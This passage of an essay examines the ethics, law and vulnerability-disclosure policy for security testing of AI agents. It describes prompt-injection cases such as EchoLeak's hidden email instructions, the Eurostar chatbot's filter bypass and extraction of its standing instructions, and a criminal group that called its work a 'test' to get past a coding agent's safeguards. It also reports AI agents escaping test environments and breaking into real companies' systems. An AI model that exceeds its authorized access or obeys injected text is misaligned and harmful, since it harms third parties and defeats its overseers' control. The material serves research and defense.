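The change is smaller than it sounds, because reviewers must still assess the ethics of every paper and the conference can still reject one on those grounds. The conference expects established methods to need little discussion, and wants authors and reviewers to concentrate on research with new or substantial risks, which would almost certainly include an attack on strangers' agents.

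The conference's 2025 guidelines gave more detailed advice on experiments without consent. USENIX told researchers to consider how much of the service's computing and human effort the experiment would use, and how it would affect the service's other users. Researchers should look for alternative methods, even if those are harder, and make the experiment smaller where they can. They can't justify a test merely by citing a similar earlier one. If they deceive participants, they should explain the deception to them afterward. Under the guidelines, it is also unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway, and then publish advice on how others might avoid it.

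Neither conference requires consent for every live test, but both ask researchers to show why testing without it was necessary and how they protected people. The Linux community forbids experiments on developers who haven't agreed to them. This difference is understandable, because a conference's rules have to cover research ranging from a single network probe to the use of a fake identity, while the Linux rule covers only experiments on its developers.

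Researchers have also proposed ways to review the ethics of a study before it starts. Hantke and colleagues mention registering studies in advance, as medical researchers do, and review boards shared among institutions. Bailey and colleagues had earlier pointed to the committees that oversee laboratory work with dangerous viruses. Those committees have more technical expertise than an ordinary ethics board and check on projects more often.

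### What carries over to AI agents

The argument that asking for consent would spoil the test is weaker for agents than for Linux maintainers or Reddit users. Telling a maintainer about a fake patch alerts the person whose attention is being studied. If an agent's operator agrees to a test, the model still gets the same input it would have gotten otherwise. But the operator might tighten the agent's settings beforehand, so secrecy matters if the researcher wants to study operators' carelessness.

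Wu and Lu's main safety measure, withdrawing a patch after a favorable reply, would not transfer well to tests of AI agents. They had time to withdraw it because a patch sits in an inbox until a person decides what to do with it. An agent with permission to act can carry out a text as soon as it accepts it, which leaves the tester little or no time to intervene.

Reading a test message costs an agent a fraction of a cent, and a test takes less human time than the Linux experiment did as long as only agents read it. On GitHub, though, people and agents often work through the same bug reports, so a false report planted to test a project's agent would be close to one of that experiment's hypocrite commits. The kernel community's guidelines say that developers have consented to receiving good-faith contributions, and a maintainer elsewhere could reasonably claim the same limit on their own consent.

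Some communities have more trust to lose than others. Linux relies on maintainers being able to assume that most contributors are honest. Moltbook was full of cryptocurrency spam when Zenity Labs began posting there, and its operators can't have expected much good faith from strangers' posts. A test there probably did less damage to trust, although the operators still hadn't agreed to it.

Testing agents with planted links raises almost the same problem as Encore. When an agent follows a planted link, the request comes from its operator's network address, and anyone who monitors that network will attribute it to the operator. A tester should therefore choose a destination that would look innocent in an employer's or government's records. A server that security companies have listed as suspicious would be a bad choice, even if its page were blank.

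Birsan's approach may be the most useful precedent for agents. He could test with permission through public registries because hardly anyone except the targeted companies would request those package names. An agent tester could give each volunteer's agent a task that leads it to an obscure page and put the injection only there. The test would take place on the open web, but few strangers' agents would have reason to visit the page.

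## Who can authorize a test, in law and in contract

Alex Birsan had permission from the companies he targeted, but none from the registries that carried his packages. A test of an AI agent can have several such gaps, because the agent depends on multiple companies and each can authorize only what it controls. The Menlo Report asks researchers to check laws and contracts beforehand, but with an agent, some of those contracts are between other parties, and the researcher may never have seen them.

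### A shop's support agent

Suppose an online shop has a support agent that looks up orders, issues small refunds and emails customers a copy of the chat. One company supplies the model, and another rents the shop the cloud servers that the agent runs on. The shop hires a researcher and signs a letter allowing her to attack the agent for a week.

The letter covers the agent and the shop's own systems. It doesn't change the shop's contract with the model vendor, which governs what anyone may send to the model through the shop's account. The vendor's filters may flag a week of attacks as abuse, even though the shop ordered them, and block the shop's account. Customers could then lose their support service.

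The cloud company has its own rules, which often let customers test what they have built but forbid anything that could slow the service for others, such as flooding it with requests. A researcher can break that rule by accident if a hijacked agent gets stuck in a loop.

The shop also cannot consent for people outside it. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes customer-service chatbots tested by Inti De Ceukelaire of the bug bounty company Intigriti. On some of them, he could use the "email me this chat" feature to send phishing messages to other people from the company's own address. If the researcher proves this flaw on a stranger, she sends them a phishing email that nobody had the right to approve. She can prove it just as well by sending the message to a second address of her own.

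| Party | What it can permit | What it can't permit |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Attacks on its agent, its instructions and its own test accounts | Breaches of the vendor's or cloud company's terms |
| Model vendor | Hostile prompts to its model, and an exemption from account suspension | Entry to the shop's order database |
| Cloud company | Tests on the servers that the shop rents | Reading what other tenants store there |
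| Customer | Use of that customer's own account and orders | Access to anyone else's |
| Recipient of an email | A test message to that person | Anything on the shop's side |

Now suppose the researcher is seeking a bounty from the model vendor, and the shop doesn't know about her. The vendor can pay her for showing that its model follows hidden instructions, but it can't authorize her to read the shop's orders. OpenAI's *Red teaming*, which describes a testing service for business customers, applies the same rule by letting them submit only assets that they own or have express authorization to test.

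A test can also violate a platform's terms even if the agent's operator consents to it. For example, a volunteer might let a researcher attack his personal shopping agent, and the researcher might plant adversarial text in a marketplace listing. The volunteer can't waive the marketplace's rules about listings, and other shoppers' agents may read the listing too.

Incidents at large AI companies in 2026 showed that a company's authorization of its own test does not cover the people the test reaches by accident. The tests measured how well models can hack, not whether outsiders can hijack them. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped from its isolated test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic suspended similar evaluations that month, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Suspends Cyber Evaluations After Finding Claude Accessed Real Company Systems* (2026). A configuration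 error then gave a Gemini model access to the internet, where it entered three real companies' systems with guessed or leaked passwords (IBTimes UK, *Gemini's Three Real-World Breaches Expose a Bigger Problem*, 2026).

The legal consequences of such accidents can go beyond hacking law. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that California's attorney general called OpenAI a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive. He has asked a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

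### What counts as hacking in the United States

The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its most relevant part punishes anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or by intentionally going beyond the access they have. It is primarily a criminal law, but a victim with losses of at least $5,000 in a year can also sue.

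In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the second half of that rule. Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to enter that part of the system, whatever his reason. It did not decide whether a contract can close off part of a system or only a technical barrier can.

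Someone who tests an agent from her own account by sending hostile prompts that the terms of service forbid has probably broken a contract without committing a federal crime. Her legal position is much worse if the agent shows her another customer's order, since she was never entitled to see that record.

It is less clear how the law on computer access applies to text planted in a public place. *Van Buren* describes access as entering a computer system or a part of it. A message on a forum doesn't enter a system, because the operator's own agent fetches it. If the agent then only opens a page on the researcher's server, it's hard to identify a computer that the researcher has entered. Silverfort's test looks more like access, because the tester's commands made other people's machines send out login names and company domains.

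A separate part of the CFAA applies regardless of access. It covers anyone who knowingly transmits a program, information, code or command and so intentionally causes damage without authorization. "Damage" means impairing data or a system. A prompt injection is easy to describe as a transmitted command, and one that made an agent delete a mailbox would cause damage, while one that only made it visit a link would not. Because the damage must be intentional, a tester whose payload was meant to be harmless but causes damage is protected, provided she can show what the payload was.

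A victim can count the reasonable cost of responding to an offense and assessing the damage toward the $5,000 threshold. At $100 an hour, 50 hours of staff time would reach it, and a security team that mistakes a harmless test for an intrusion could spend that long on it in a week. The company would still have to prove the other elements of its claim.

#### The Justice Department's promise

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Companies have since adopted versions of its definition in their own policies. IBM (2025), for example, protects testing whose sole purpose is to examine a security flaw, if the tester designs the work to avoid harm and uses the results mainly to improve security. The department's definition covers harm to individuals or the public, and IBM's also includes harm to IBM.

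The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so a state can still bring charges under its own law, and a company can still sue. The department can also change the policy without asking Congress. A tester who leaves injections for strangers' agents may not meet the policy's definition, because it's difficult to design a test to avoid harm without knowing what those agents can reach.

#### Copyright

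In American copyright law, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking the technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years, on the Copyright Office's recommendation. One exemption covers good-faith security research, but only on a device the researcher has lawfully acquired or with authorization from the owner or operator of the system. Researchers therefore need permission under this law as well to test an agent on somebody else's server.

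In the 2024 round, researchers asked for a new exemption from section 1201 to study bias and other harmful behavior in generative AI, and the Librarian refused. The Copyright Office reasoned, fairly, that the researchers' problems came mostly from companies' control over their own platforms, such as their power to close accounts, which an exemption wouldn't change. The next round of exemptions is due in October 2027.

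### Whether a platform can keep agents out

Until recently the best precedent for platforms was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a site that gathered people's social media contacts in one place, and Facebook users had given it access to their accounts. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the appeals court held that Facebook could revoke that access even though the users had consented, and that Power broke the CFAA by continuing after a cease-and-desist letter.

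Amazon tried to apply this rule to AI agents. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity before and after the launch that the assistant was not welcome, then sued in November 2025. In March 2026 a district judge barred the assistant from Amazon's site while the case went on.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban on August 4 in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). The outcome depended on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back directions for the next step. Only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant as a tool, and that Perplexity probably doesn't. They distinguished *Power Ventures* partly because the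 court in that case had assumed access without discussing it.

They also worried that if Perplexity were a hacker under Amazon's theory, the shoppers who used its assistant might be accomplices. Because the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, courts resolve real ambiguity in it against liability.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On September 10, the court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

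The case makes it harder for a platform to treat the developer of a user's agent as a hacker just because the platform has refused consent, but it doesn't oblige any platform to admit agents. A footnote says that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and the judges expressly left other kinds of claim open. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose developer's servers connect to the site directly. Many agents run on their developers' servers, so the second condition could often apply.

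McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling as better precedent but notes that it doesn't overturn *Power Ventures*. In the same post, law professor Eric Goldman adds that if the user is the one accessing the site, the platform may take action against the user. A volunteer who lends her shopping agent to a researcher should know about this risk before she agrees.

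Nobody in the case had hijacked an agent, so the judges had no reason to ask who "accesses" a system when an agent follows a stranger's orders. But they treated the agent as a tool of the person whose task it performs. An agent hijacked by planted text performs the tester's task with the operator's passwords, so under that reasoning a court could say that the tester entered the operator's accounts. The judges left open whether a company might control an assistant so closely that the company itself gains entry.

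This argument is easier to make under California's hacking law, which applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or "causes" one "to be accessed". That wording fits injections well, because an injection is meant to cause a computer to do something. The law also has no $5,000 threshold in the passages that the judges discuss.

### Britain and the European Union

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is broader than the CFAA. A person commits an offense by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access that they know is unauthorized, even if they obtain nothing and cause no loss. The act as passed has no defense for good-faith research, and British security companies have campaigned for one for years. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defense for researchers who find and report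 vulnerabilities. Testers in Britain can't rely on a proposed defense, so written authorization matters even more there than in the United States.

EU law sets a minimum and leaves much to the member states. A 2013 directive requires them to criminalize intentional access to computer systems without right, at least where the person gets past a security measure and the case isn't minor. The NIS2 directive of 2022 requires each state to name a coordinator for vulnerability disclosure, and its preamble encourages states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers. Belgium has gone further since 2023 by protecting researchers who test without prior permission, as long as they do no more than necessary and report promptly.

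Portugal adopted a similar exemption in December 2025, but excluded social engineering. OpenAI classes prompt injection as social engineering. It is unclear whether a Portuguese court would also count deceiving a machine as social engineering.

These differences matter most for text that anyone's agent can read. Zenity Labs' link drew visits from more than 70 countries, and a lawyer would struggle to say which of those countries' laws applied to the person who posted it.

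### What a safe harbor can promise

A safe harbor is a promise not to pursue researchers who follow stated rules. Security programs have offered them for years, but many were written for ordinary software. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. A ban can end a project just as a lawsuit can, at almost no cost to the company.

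*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) therefore proposed two promises. The *legal* safe harbor would protect good-faith research from legal action if the researcher follows established disclosure practice. The *technical* safe harbor would protect the researcher's account from termination. The paper puts most weight on who decides what counts as good faith. It found that Meta and Anthropic reserved that judgment to their own "sole discretion", so the promise gives little protection to a researcher whose findings embarrass the company.

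On January 20, the bug bounty company HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that companies can adopt to give researchers clear authorization and legal protection for testing AI systems. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the safe harbor builds on the Justice Department's policy and on HackerOne's earlier safe harbor for ordinary security research. CyberScoop also notes that the new one is meant to cover fields such as AI safety, where a finding may be an unintended output rather than a conventional security flaw.

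HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the guide to that earlier text, says that a company and a researcher who disagree about good faith should look to common best practice in security research. Longpre and his co-authors might partly like this approach, since it doesn't leave the answer to the company alone, although the guide names no judge either. The guide also asks researchers to clear borderline conduct with the company first. Researchers testing agents will have to do this often, because so much of what they do is borderline.

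| Protection | Threat it addresses | Threat that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy | Federal charges under the CFAA | State charges, lawsuits, account bans |
| Legal safe harbor | Legal action by the company that promises it | Action by the other companies involved, account bans |
| Technical safe harbor | Suspension by the company that promises it | Suspension by the other companies involved, and legal action unless the two promises come together |

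No version of the safe harbor fully protects a researcher who tests the shop's support agent. If the model vendor adopts both promises, she is safe from the vendor, but the shop can still sue her over its order records, and the vendor can't stop it. Every company in the chain would have to adopt a safe harbor to cover the whole test, and even then their promises would not bind customers or strangers.

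One objection is that attackers would claim the same protection. *Russian-Speaking Hackers Told Cursor AI It Was a 'Test'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that a ransomware group that called its work a test got past a coding agent's safety restrictions and used the agent against seven companies.

This objection is weak against the legal promise, because a company decides whether to sue after the event, when it can see whether the person took data, demanded money or sent a report. HackerOne's guide explicitly excludes extortion, and the promise doesn't protect a ransomware group that has broken its conditions.

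The technical promise is harder to defend in its simplest form, because a filter has to act during the attack, when a researcher's prompts and a criminal's can be identical. For example, when OpenAI's systems blocked an account because an agent had read a safety benchmark, they could hardly have detected that the agent was only looking for a missing file. Longpre and his co-authors have suggested letting trusted outside bodies vet researchers beforehand, and giving suspended researchers a proper appeal. Vetting would answer most of the objection, but it would favor university researchers over independent ones, who find many of the flaws. An appeal is fairer to independent researchers but comes after the account has been suspended, possibly in the middle of an experiment.

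### Eurostar's chatbot

Testers can meet a hostile reception even when they have formal permission. In 2025 Ross Donald of the British security firm Pen Test Partners was using the website of Eurostar, the cross-Channel train operator, when he began to examine its customer chatbot. Eurostar hadn't commissioned the test, but its published policy invited people to report vulnerabilities. In *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, City AM said it understood that the work was within the policy's scope.

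The chatbot answered questions and returned links to help pages, so it was barely an agent. Donald found that the server checked only the latest message in a conversation for forbidden content, so he could alter earlier messages to get past the filter and make the bot reveal its standing instructions and model name. He could also make it display web code of his choosing in his own chat window. The server accepted made-up conversation identifiers, so one user's planted code might have been able to appear in another user's chat, though he didn't try this.

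He reported the flaws on June 11 and wrote again on June 18, but got no answer either time. On July 7 his firm reached Eurostar's head of security through LinkedIn, according to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*. The head of security told the firm to use the disclosure program, which it had already done. Eurostar had handed that program to an outside company around the time he sent his report, and could find no record of it.

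The firm says that during these exchanges a Eurostar security executive suggested its persistence could look like blackmail. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) quotes Donald's reply that blackmail requires a threat and there had been none. Eurostar later admitted it had overlooked the first email.

Eurostar told City AM that the chatbot had no access to other systems, that customer data sat behind a login and was never at risk, that it had promptly addressed issues found in early testing, and that it encourages responsible disclosure. In the statement as City AM quotes it, Eurostar doesn't mention the blackmail remark. The claim about customer data is consistent with what Donald found, but "promptly" is hard to reconcile with the 26 days between the first report and the first human contact.

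It isn't clear whether Eurostar fixed everything. In *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*, Willing (2025) writes that Pen Test Partners confirmed the repairs before publishing on December 22, but also quotes Donald wondering whether Eurostar had "fully fixed every issue".

The sharpest criticism of the report came from a developer of the testing tool Promptfoo, who writes as mldangelo and argues that most of the findings weren't vulnerabilities, because Donald never reached another person's data or made Eurostar's bot do anything it shouldn't. Some AI companies publish their bots' standing instructions anyway. The developer considers the display of web code a real but minor bug, and the rest advice on good engineering.

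That's a reasonable assessment of the severity, but it doesn't excuse how Eurostar treated the report. The same critic notes that trying to open other users' chats would have been out of scope. Because Donald stayed within his authorization, he couldn't show the harm that would have made the report hard to dismiss. Eurostar could have solved this by giving him two test accounts and letting him try to access one from the other.

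## What vendors accept as a reportable fault

Ross Donald and his critic largely agreed about what Eurostar's chatbot had done, but not about whether it was a vulnerability. A single company can also be undecided about whether a hijacked agent counts as one. According to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*, a researcher known as Wunderwuzzi used prompt injection to make Claude read a user's private data and upload it to the researcher's own Anthropic account. Anthropic first classified the report as a "model safety issue" rather than a security vulnerability, and said users should watch Claude and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly. It later acknowledged that such attacks were in scope for reporting.

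Anthropic treated the same attack first as a weakness of the model, then as something for users to watch for, and finally as a vulnerability. The label matters because vendors normally fix vulnerabilities and often pay people who report them. They may leave a known weakness for future training, and may respond to a user's mistake only by adding a line to the documentation.

### Three readings of a hijacked agent

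The case for calling prompt injection a vulnerability rests on the outcome. If a stranger's email makes an assistant send out its owner's bank statements, the owner has lost the same data as in an ordinary break-in. The international disclosure standard's broad definition of a vulnerability fits this reading. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) likewise describe the view that a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. This reading also makes the company that connected an unreliable model to a mailbox responsible for the result.

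Vendors who call susceptibility to adversarial prompts a known weakness can reply that every language model has it and that it may never be completely fixed. A report of one more successful prompt is then of little use to the vendor, because a different prompt will probably work after the vendor has trained the model to resist this one. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI's argument that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* made a related point about misuse in general, describing such risks as "often inherent to product features" and calling for protections against large-scale exploitation, often without disabling the feature. If every successful prompt received a CVE, the public catalog would fill with entries that no defender could act on.

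The third reading, that the operator made a mistake, is most convincing when someone has switched off a protection. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode that accepts file edits automatically. Under Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026, the user who turned this mode on is responsible if other software on the machine then runs an altered file. Anthropic's documentation also makes users responsible for reviewing commands before they approve them. A developer can't know which folder on a customer's laptop holds the payroll. If developers were at fault for every misuse of a permission, their only safe response would be to remove permissions that people want.

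But an operator is at fault only for something they had a fair chance to prevent. Someone approving an agent's next step usually can't see the hidden text that prompted it. Someone who has approved forty harmless commands in a morning is unlikely to read the next one closely, and Anthropic's own documentation lists measures against this "prompt fatigue". Advising operators to watch Claude the whole time is worse, because it removes much of the reason for having an agent.

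Vendors have a better argument when they say that a weakness is already known, but that alone doesn't justify rejecting a report. SQL injection was also a well-known type of attack, and researchers still reported it in each affected product. The fault worth reporting is the route from text that a stranger can write to an action that the operator wouldn't have allowed. The particular sentence that misled the model matters much less. A developer can often close the route by removing a tool, blocking an outgoing channel or adding a confirmation step, even if the model remains just as easy to mislead.

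### EchoLeak

In June 2025, for example, the security firm Aim Security described EchoLeak, an attack that exploited a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's email and documents. The attacker sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files, and its answer caused private data to be sent to the attacker's server without the employee clicking on anything.

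The email's hidden instructions got past a Microsoft filter meant to catch them. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, repaired it on its own servers and gave it an identifier, CVE-2025-32711, even though it could have called the flaw a general weakness of language models. It said it knew of no customers who had been attacked. The repair closed the route by which the data left, but it didn't make the model immune to hidden instructions.

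Copilot's customers had nothing to install, so the identifier was mainly a public record that the flaw had existed. That record can still help a company decide how much of its email an assistant should read. Such records are far from routine. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the three companies paid for flaws in GitHub-connected agents and then kept quiet about them.

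### What 264 vendors' policies cover

Piao and colleagues studied how vendors treat AI faults in general. Their sample was 264 vendors, after removing duplicates, from nine categories of AI product listed by the research firm Gartner. They looked for each vendor's disclosure policy in the contact files that websites publish for security researchers, on bug bounty platforms and through web searches, and read the 168 policies they found. To check their method, two researchers separately classified the same 100 passages about AI and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

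The team found no disclosure channel for 96 of the vendors (36%). About 40% ran a bounty program, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest offered little more than an email address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Among companies that supply models, 48% did.

When a policy does name a type of AI fault, it may do so to accept it or to rule it out.

| Type of fault | Times named | Times accepted | Share accepted |
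|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a security goal, such as access to another customer's data | 32 | 29 | 91% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreak | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 7 | 1 | 14% |

(The paper's summary puts hallucination at 17%, but one acceptance and six refusals make 14%. The higher figure is probably one divided by six.)

The 71% acceptance rate for prompt injection is based on only 14 mentions, so one vendor changing its policy would move it by seven points. The ten vendors that accept such reports are less than 4% of the 264 vendors. The rest don't necessarily refuse them, since most don't mention prompt injection, and a general policy may cover it. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, even though its policy didn't mention AI vulnerabilities.

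Vendors accept jailbreaks much less often, and there is a good reason to treat them differently. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce something its vendor tries to block, such as instructions for a weapon. The user is the attacker, and nobody else's account or data need be involved. When an agent is hijacked, there is a victim who never asked for the harmful action. In explaining why it rejects jailbreak reports, Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing it may be infeasible. Hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, usually involve no attacker.

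The acceptance rate in the table is highest for faults that the policies define by the damage, without mentioning the technique. Researchers could describe their findings the same way. A report that a stranger can read another customer's orders is harder to dismiss than one that describes the same attack as getting around the model's instructions.

#### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three groups by how they treat AI reports:

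- *Proactive* vendors (46, or 17%) tell researchers how to report AI faults. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports and explain what they want. Another 29 add AI products or faults to their ordinary lists, and eight offer an unpaid side channel such as a safety mailbox.
- *Silent* vendors (115, or 44%) have a policy that doesn't mention AI. For 49 of these, the bounty platform that hosts the program lets researchers label a report as an AI fault, but there is no assurance that the vendor will accept it.
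- *Restrictive* vendors (103, or 39%) include the 96 without a channel and seven that explicitly refuse AI reports. One of the seven, the bank Nubank, described its exclusion of applications built on language models as temporary.

(The 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53, five more than the 48 whose policies supposedly mention AI. The paper doesn't explain the difference.)

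The label "restrictive" is a little unfair to a start-up that has never written a policy, although researchers struggle to report flaws in either case. Among the vendors that exclude particular AI faults, eight said the fault had no demonstrable security impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said the fault could not be reliably reproduced, and only two said a patch was impossible. That last argument is less common in the policies than in the public debate.

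The policies also cover only some of the problems that are publicly reported. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the reported incidents in the study, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about them. Piao and colleagues recommend separate reporting and monitoring for these problems, and don't conclude that bounties should cover them all. This seems sensible, because a bounty team trained to repair software can do little for someone who reports a biased answer.

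These results are somewhat dated. The policy changes they tracked run to August 2025, and most came in 2023 or later. A 2026 conference poster by Piao, Li and Woods, under the same title, summarizes the study but adds no new data. The largest known change since the study is at OpenAI, which it had listed among the vendors with only a side channel.

### Four vendors' rules on prompt injection

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a safety bounty for AI faults that don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts reports of attacks in which third-party text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or perform a harmful action, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time. The program excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms. Rewards went up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches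 Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

The 50% rule makes reports easy to check. If an attack works half the time, OpenAI's staff have a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once in five tries. For an attack that works 5% of the time, they would need 59 tries to have a 95% chance. But the threshold reflects how easy an attack is to check more than how dangerous it is, since an attack that rarely works can still hijack many agents if it is placed on a busy page. OpenAI could keep its threshold for quick payment and still accept attacks that succeed less often from researchers who supply a full record of their trials.

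*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced Google's separate reward program for AI in October 2025. The program covers security faults and some kinds of abuse under one set of rules, while concerns about content go through each product's feedback button. According to OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, the reports Google wants include an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. SecurityWeek reports rewards of up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 for stealing sensitive data.

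Anthropic's public bounty policy covers its infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which researchers can report by email. The policy doesn't name prompt injection, so researchers have to infer from cases like Wunderwuzzi's that a hijack which steals data is eligible. It welcomes reports of ways around the permission prompt in Claude Code, but warns that Anthropic will probably close many as duplicates while it works on a broader fix.

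Microsoft has the clearest scale. It rates a prompt injection as critical if it steals another user's data or performs privileged actions on their behalf without any click, and as important if the victim has to click on something. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer version of Copilot, excludes injections that affect only the attacker and refers faults in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. The program pays up to $8,000 for manipulating a model's response, $12,000 for disclosing information and $30,000 for injecting code. An attack that fits several categories earns the highest single award, so here too researchers benefit from describing the effect.

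| Vendor | Prompt injection that causes an action | What the researcher has to show | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Accepted | The attack hijacks a victim's agent at least half the time and does harm | Jailbreaks |
| Google | Accepted | For the top rewards, a change to a victim's account or data | Content concerns |
| Anthropic | Not named | A working attack on infrastructure or code | Jailbreaks, hallucinations, effects of automatically accepted edits |
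| Microsoft (Copilot) | Accepted | Harm to the security of someone other than the attacker | Leaked standing instructions, faults in OpenAI's models |

Three of the four vendors explicitly accept reports of a hijack that harms somebody. The largest vendors therefore no longer treat serious cases of prompt injection as merely a known weakness, though they still treat less serious cases that way.

Microsoft asks for proof of harm to someone other than the attacker, and OpenAI asks for a hijacked victim, but a careful researcher won't attack a stranger to provide either. Researchers can instead use two accounts of their own, one as the attacker and the other as the victim. Microsoft asks testers to create a test account, and Anthropic forbids attacks that would compromise other people's accounts. None of the four asks how many real operators are exposed, and test accounts can't show this.

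Differences in rewards may still lead researchers to mislabel faults. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI raised its top reward for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000. OpenAI can move a report between its security and safety programs. If the safety program still pays at most a few thousand dollars, a researcher has a strong reason to argue that a hijacked agent belongs in the security program.

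### Faults that don't fit the software model

Some faults remain hard to classify even when everyone argues in good faith. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) explain why the disclosure process for software suits AI models poorly. A program usually either has a bug or doesn't, while people expect a model to make some mistakes. Fixing a flaw may mean retraining the model or redefining its purpose. Many vendors also update models on their own servers without a visible version number, so nobody can reproduce the fault afterward.

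A report that a spam filter missed one email is nearly worthless, because everyone knows it will miss some, but a report describing an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable. The same distinction applies to agents. One hijack in 200 attempts with assorted texts may be part of the model's known error rate, but a single text that succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts is a method an attacker can use.

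Cattell and colleagues propose a broader term, *flaw*, for any unexpected model behavior outside the model's defined intent and scope. Vendors would have to state both in an extended version of the model card, a standard document about what a model is for and how well it performs. Researchers would report flaws, an automated process would help reproduce them, and a public list would catalog them, as CVE does for software vulnerabilities.

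Under this definition, a vendor could state in the model card that its agent may sometimes follow instructions on web pages, and then reject every report of a hijack as expected behavior. To close this loophole, the proposal would allow the scope to expand to common uses that the vendor didn't foresee, and an independent panel would settle disputes and unusual cases.

The panel is the part that agent researchers need most, because under current programs the vendor judges reports about its own product. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, updated in November 2026, allow a researcher to request one second review within 30 days, after which Microsoft's decision is final. The CVE system is more open, since a dispute over an identifier can go from the organization that issues it to MITRE. A panel could settle disputes only if vendors agreed to accept its rulings, and the vendors most likely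 to reject fair reports have the least reason to agree. But even a nonbinding opinion from outsiders, if published, would make an unreasonable rejection more embarrassing.

In *From bugs to bypasses*, published in September 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute consider whether disclosure programs could also cover safeguard bypasses, meaning ways around the protections that stop a model from giving dangerous help. They think such programs could be useful if a developer has good basic security, defines the scope clearly and can track and reproduce the reports. They also warn that sorting the reports takes a lot of work.

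This guidance mostly covers jailbreaks, so it doesn't settle what to do about a hijacked agent. But it shows that a vendor can run an orderly program for faults it never expects to eliminate, which weakens the argument that a fault without a complete fix is unsuitable for disclosure. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a later proposal for reporting AI flaws, still finds significant gaps in vendors' programs, including unclear reporting channels and narrow limits on what researchers may report.

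### Too many reports

AI has made plausible reports very easy to write, which makes it harder in practice for vendors to accept more kinds of fault. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to the bounty platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, and that most were false or of low quality. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had suspended their paid bounty in January for the same reason.

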